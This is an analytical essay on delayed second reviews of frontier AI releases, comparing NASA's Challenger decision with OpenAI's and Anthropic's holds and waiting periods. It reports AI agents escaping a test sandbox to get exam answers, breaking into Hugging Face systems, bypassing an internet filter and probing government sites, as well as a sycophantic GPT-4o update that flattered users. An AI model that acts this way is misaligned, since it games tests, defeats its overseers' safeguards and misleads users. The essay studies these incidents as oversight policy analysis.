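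A representative of the testing team, also unnamed, gave a more favourable account. He had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that a week had been enough for the tests, though it was "squeezed", and that afterwards the team told itself not to do it again. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

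The preparation made the tests run faster but gave no one more time to think about the results. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's release committee, that it would have little time to analyse them. A structured delay would have helped the group directly, because its members could have kept studying the results after the first approval and still reversed it.

The fallback plan was a clever way to reduce the same pressure. With a tested substitute ready, someone could object to the new version without cancelling the launch, which made objecting much easier. Other companies could copy this without adding a delay, provided they have an earlier version good enough to launch. It wouldn't help if both versions had the fault.

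A longer review might well have reached the same verdict. Even the employees who complained about the schedule had expected GPT-4o to pass.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was now improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

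Both sides could be right. An automated test can do in an hour what once took people several days, so a company that runs the same tests faster hasn't necessarily made them worse. But automation doesn't help committee members read the results faster, and more frequent updates give them more results to read. The newspaper described a general practice, so outsiders can't ask whether another week would have changed a particular release. They can ask that about an update OpenAI launched two weeks later.

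### The update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It turned out to be sycophantic, not only flattering users but also endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI then published a frank account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than any other AI release decision.

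The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers similar to those users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

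The company then reviewed the finished model in four ways. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. In a fourth, less formal check, experienced staff talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related ones, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

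OpenAI had good metrics, but a few people were uneasy about the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

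OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, and the doubters spoke up, so neither hurry nor conformity explains the mistake very well. OpenAI may have left out some pressure, since companies rarely disclose it, and it says only that "we" decided, not which person or committee. But if the account is accurate and complete, the decision-makers heard the warning and gave it too little weight.

Users' approval helped to train the model and then helped to justify releasing it. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well in a trial that measured whether people were pleased. This is an example of correlated errors between two reviewers, although the "reviewers" here were a training signal and a user trial.

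Two more weeks, or a second group reading the same favourable figures, would therefore have changed little. But a second reviewer who hadn't seen the figures and asked each uneasy tester for the conversations that had bothered them might have recognised the problem. The company's researchers could then have tried to build a test for it during the delay. Of the AI cases, this one most strongly supports a delayed second review, but only if the reviewers go back to the dissenters and gather new evidence.

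Such a review would also have needed a broad remit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks under a framework that the company had updated nine days before the rollout. OpenAI had just moved persuasion out of the framework, which had never tracked sycophancy. If the company had required a second review only of the group's decisions, the reviewers would have had no reason to check the model update for sycophancy.

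OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other tests and user trials.
- It would give more weight to staff who try out the model by hand.
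- In some cases it would first offer a model to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

There seems to be no public account of whether all these changes are still in place. The first is the most important because it would let a tester's unease stop a launch. But it depends on leaders acting on that unease even when the numbers look good, which they had just failed to do. None of the changes sets a waiting time or gives the decision to different people. The volunteer trial comes closest to a second review, though volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do.

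### Hurried approvals that did no harm

The original GPT-4o launch of May 2024 may be an example of a hurried decision that turned out well, which people remember less than the ones that ended badly. OpenAI shortened the review and approved the model, and none of these reports describes a resulting biological or cyber disaster. This doesn't prove the approval was right, since misuse can stay hidden. But if it was right, waiting another two weeks would only have delayed users' access to a safe model.

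NASA had cases like this too. The six flights after the launch constraint all returned safely, although their boosters had the same faulty joint. Some of the approvals for those flights may well have been hurried. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that the rising launch rate was overloading his office and that it had trouble keeping its paperwork in order. No commission investigated the approvals at the time, because nobody had died.

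It is impossible to measure the effect of hurry by studying only disasters. Suppose a company hurries half of its reviews and the hurry makes no difference. About half of its disasters will still follow a hurried review, and in those cases an investigator will find a tight schedule, tired staff and someone who wanted more time. To learn whether the hurry mattered, she would have to know how often the same conditions came before releases that went well.

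Knowing the outcome also affects which evidence people collect. Of the 15 working engineers on the call before the Challenger launch, the Commission took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. It was shocked by the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but it hadn't pulled the charts for other shuttle parts, where Vaughan found the same words. It reported that a 1977 memo had called the booster's design unacceptable. According to Vaughan, the memo said that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and then listed ways to fix it. Time pressure also harmed the Commission's own review, because it had only three months and depended on staff to summarise a huge archive.

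The witnesses have interests as well. NASA's managers were defending their reputations, and Thiokol's engineers had been proved right by the disaster. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is candid, but about a mistake that was already public. The New Yorker's investigation draws on memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI to found competing companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes. These interests are a reason to trust dates and documents more than what people say they would have done, though they don't make the witnesses' statements false.

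Vaughan's account also has critics. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, most offered only small factual corrections, but Boisjoly was angry and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because if NASA's culture had settled the outcome in advance, no extra review could have changed it. But Vaughan also found that the same booster engineers had once asked for a delay and got two months. Comparing that decision with the Challenger launch could show why they succeeded that time, perhaps because they had stronger data or more time before the launch.

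OpenAI could make a similar comparison. By its own count, it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Overruling the testers in April 2025 was more reasonable than it now looks if they had also felt that the harmless updates were slightly off. But if they had objected only to the bad update, a second reviewer should take such objections very seriously. OpenAI hasn't published what its testers said about the other updates.

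## Delays that AI companies have used or proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models, or stopped work on them, several times in 2026. Most of these pauses were unplanned. The company stopped because something had gone wrong or looked dangerous, and resumed when it felt ready. Nearly everything publicly known about the pauses comes from the two companies, and neither has reported a measured gain in safety from them.

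### OpenAI's holds

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity exam. The agents then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any job where they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

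On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused some internal work on the model to add stricter safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a broader pause, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff tightened the security of its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses, and expanded monitoring of models at work.

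OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer, while staff ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that "we" had paused the training. The press reports don't name the person or committee that decided to stop or restart.

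The job-by-job restart is the part of this episode that most resembles a second review. OpenAI had already allowed these jobs to run, but staff had to look at them again before they could continue. Jobs that needed a more secure environment stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to one, starting with safety and alignment work. But staff were checking whether the surrounding computer systems could contain the model, which is a narrower question than whether to release it to the public.

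OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, if a committee runs out of time to review a model before its launch date, the company usually releases it anyway. A company could apply OpenAI's default to releases by holding any model with an unanswered objection. The people who wanted to launch would then have the most reason to settle the objection quickly.

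OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use. Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the company accepted higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

The next hold came within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its added safeguards, but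 gave no date.

A few days later Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within users' limits in internal tests. This hold matters most for release decisions because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a test result. It suggests that a first review can sometimes stop a launch without a second one, at least when the tests find a definite problem and the company has just had a very public failure.

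### Anthropic's holds

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was for Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June, and that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a critical commentator's blog. Holding back a model protects the public only if the company can also keep others from accessing it, and the blog reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

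On 30 November Amodei disclosed three more holds. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting attempts to use a model for harm weren't good enough, and this delayed some launches. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. And it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January.

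News reports sometimes confuse delays to training with delays to release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release, but they apply to training a model that doesn't exist yet. The release hold has no fixed length.

Amodei said no security incident had caused the training delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic wanted time to align the next model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of the most senior people who had been making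 models more capable. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Readers can't tell from that figure how serious the issues were or how many of them staff would have fixed anyway.

| What the company held | Trigger | Length | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of danger in Astra | Two weeks | OpenAI resumed after securing its systems |
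| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it after smaller runs and tests |
| OpenAI: work with its most capable models that involved tools | An agent got past an internet filter | Open-ended | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its limits in tests | Open-ended | Not clear |
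| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Open-ended | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic: full internal deployment of one model | Unfinished testing and controls | Not disclosed | Not clear |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | None; the company calls it precautionary | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

Most of these holds require the company to satisfy itself that it can go ahead, which is where a cautious reviewer would want the burden of proof, whereas the Thiokol engineers had to prove that Challenger wasn't ready. But the company also judges whether it has met that burden. An open-ended hold can also create time pressure, since every extra week costs more and people will keep asking when it will end. A fixed wait avoids this problem because nobody can shorten it by arguing.

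Anthropic's training delay includes a second review in January, when the company will assess whether its security and safety have improved enough. It says it will wait longer if they haven't. Outsiders will find the delay hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing does mention a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. The embedded evaluators might be able to confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

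### The 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it finishes training any future model that "advances the frontier", it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work from the first day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic calls the wait experimental.

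The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a better Claude can immediately speed up work on its successor. For two weeks, researchers working on capabilities will have to use an older model. This is a fairly small sacrifice, because the older model still works and the company doesn't have to give up any sales.

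The 14 days begin when training ends, whether or not a committee has approved anything. Staff can prepare the launch during that time, so the rule doesn't delay the public release. If Anthropic released a model within the 14 days, customers could use it for AI research before Anthropic's own capabilities researchers could. Such an early release would be unusual, since testing and launch preparation often take longer than two weeks, but the announced rule doesn't prevent it.

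None of the published descriptions mentions a second decision at the end of the ban, which seems to lapse on the fifteenth day unless someone at Anthropic extends it. A safety tester who found something alarming on day ten could presumably raise it, but the announced rule doesn't require anyone to listen before capabilities research begins. The wait would become a delayed second review if Anthropic required a named person or group to review the two weeks of test results and approve the model's use.

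Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work. Suppose a researcher uses the new model to learn why training runs sometimes produce deceptive answers. What she learns could make the next model both more honest and more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't promise that anyone will check compliance during the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. Without a log, outsiders can't tell whether the rule changed the researchers' work or they mostly ignored it.

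### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer delay on every frontier company. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) quotes Amodei comparing the delay to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

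There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the estimate hard for others to check. If the estimate is right, safety reviewers may soon have half as long between models as they used to, and the time pressure would come from faster research as well as from launch dates.

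A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. A 14-day wait keeps a company's newest model out of capabilities research for about 8 per cent of the time if the company trains a new model every six months, and for nearly half the time if it trains one every month. A 60-day wait takes up a third of a six-month cycle, and a 90-day wait about half.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much each wait would slow AI development. The table gives his median estimates.

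| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay is estimated to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, and because the delay happens once, whereas the 14-day wait would recur with each new model. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and headlines about the six weeks probably drew attention to the less important of the two delays.

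These estimates depend on a model of future technology, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he also assumed that the law would cover every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. OpenAI's five updates to GPT-4o in a year suggest that companies already release improvements this way for other reasons.

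The estimates also measure how much later something would happen, not whether anyone would use the time to make better decisions. Other parts of Amodei's proposal matter more for improving those decisions. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he had already asked for compulsory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research.

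A government test would effectively be a second review by different people with the power to say no. Amodei's waiting period would give them time only for decisions about using a model in research, because the company could still sell the model during that period. Congress could fix this by requiring the tests to finish before release, whether or not it also set a minimum number of days.

### Time to build and time to check

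A fixed number of days may be too long for a simple update and too short for a strange new model. *Who Can Say No?*, from October 2026, proposes measuring how long checking takes. For each generation of model, the company would publish two figures:

1. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release.
2. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope it fixed beforehand. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

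Neither figure proves that a model is safe, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was. The concern is that a company will train or release a new model before anyone has dealt with the important questions about the previous one, which the paper calls review debt. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and its only review team needs four months for each. The team finishes its first two reviews in months 7 and 11, so after a year the company has four finished models and two finished reviews. The fourth review ends in month 19, seven months after that model was finished. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready.

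Each company would also state in advance what it must finish before the next important step, such as certain tests or the investigation of a serious incident. If that work isn't finished by then, the company would pause until it is. It could shorten the pause honestly by hiring more reviewers, or dishonestly by asking them to check less. The paper therefore calls for an outside supervisor to keep both clocks and an independent body to define a completed review.

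Its example is the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A 14-day wait after the first signs would have ended long before the audit, and a 60-day wait would have ended at about the same time as the audit. This is only one incident, and OpenAI might have understood it sooner if someone had had to explain the traffic by a certain date.

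Under the proposal, companies would first publish the two figures, along with who can stop a release and who can overrule them. A contract would then give an outside supervisor the power to stop the release of any model above a set capability level, and legislation would come last. Publishing alone doesn't slow a company down, so a single company could begin next week.

The idea has not been tested at an AI company. The paper supports it with fifty older practices, from quarantine to the recall of faulty cars, but these were picked as illustrations, so they can't show how often such practices fail. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The two figures would still be useful for testing a delayed second review. If time to check were regularly five weeks, a company that made its second decision after two weeks would be deciding before the checking was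 finished.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, don't seem to require a fixed wait or a second review before a company releases a frontier model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several recent state laws as requiring companies to document and publish their safety practices. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when releasing it, so the company can approve the model, publish the report and launch on the same day.

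California can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a company that wrote a 14-day second review into its framework would take on a legal duty that its competitors don't have. This gives companies a reason not to specify the length of a review in their frameworks.

The White House Accord doesn't set a waiting time either. In Congress, the strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. Amodei's proposal is much milder, and when he published it, he named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

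### Rivals and smaller companies

While Anthropic waited, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A Google manager had already spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. A company that waits alone may lose customers and influence to a less careful one without making the public any safer.

Amodei proposes binding every frontier company by law. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that, until such a law exists, companies sign a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. Either approach would work better on American competitors than on Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most. If Chinese developers didn't slow down too, a wait of two or three months would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and more if the waits accumulated.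 Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. That might work for a while, but it makes the case for waiting depend on a trade policy that AI companies don't control.

How much a company loses also depends on the kind of wait. During a research wait, it can still sell its new model, so it loses some speed but little revenue. During a wait before public release, it loses sales from the first day. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delays, but this may not mean that investors were unworried about the cost, because Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

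Delay may also favour big companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules suit firms that can afford many lawyers, established companies get to write them and shut others out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same tests and wait with a fraction of the money. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms but not the few about to become competitors.

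*Who Can Say No?* suggests proportionate rules and shared supervision to reduce the burden, but acknowledges that these wouldn't remove it. Waiting probably burdens small companies less than paperwork does, because it needs no legal department. But a small company with a single product may have nothing else to sell during a three-month wait, whereas a large one can rely on income from its older models. Lawmakers could allow for this by applying the longest waits to research use, where they don't interrupt sales.

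### Who controls the wait

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his own company was winning it. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Le Pogam raises the opposite worry, that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

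Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law group, liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the company's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Amodei now says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. People can judge whether he means it by the bills Anthropic supports in the new Congress.

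A fixed wait is harder for a company to influence than an official's judgement about risk. An official who has become too friendly with a company can persuade herself that its safeguards are adequate, but she would find it harder to ignore that only 40 days of a 60-day wait have passed. She could still decide that a model isn't capable enough for the rule to apply, or grant an exception, so the law would need to define clearly which models it covers, and the agency would have to publish its exceptions. *Who Can Say No?* recommends publishing every override with a name and a reason, and making supervisors wait before they take a job at a company they supervised.

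### A formality, or too little

A company could obey a waiting rule without learning anything from it, for example by leaving a finished model untouched for two weeks, holding a short meeting and launching as planned. Zvi doubts that compulsory risk reports and audits will constrain companies, and fears that companies will write them only to satisfy the law. He says Anthropic already has one document for California law and a separate policy that it actually uses.

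The best reply is to require evidence that the second decision can differ from the first. *Who Can Say No?* calls for a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested. It argues that the number of decisions changed after a challenge reveals more than the number of stops, since frequent stops may only mean that earlier checks were poor. Anthropic's 14-day wait provides a number, but the company has so far not announced who must decide at the end. A company could name that person without lengthening the wait.

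Other critics think these waits do too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing Amodei proposed would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He also favours limiting companies' computing power for AI research, whereas Amodei prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

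Amodei answers that a full stop would let authoritarian states go first and would give up great benefits. The two men disagree about how long the safety problem will take to solve, and no waiting period will settle that. The objection matters less for release decisions, because a two-week delay may be long enough for a tester to finish an experiment or an executive to read the full report, even if it may barely change the date of superintelligence.

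Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose, so approving models one at a time could give companies a stamp of approval for continuing dangerously. If they are right, a second group of reviewers would have the same trouble as the first, however long it waited. A company could hold any model with an unexplained test result, but it might then have to hold nearly all of them. Lifland shares much of this doubt about risk assessment but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he thinks trusting the companies is worse.
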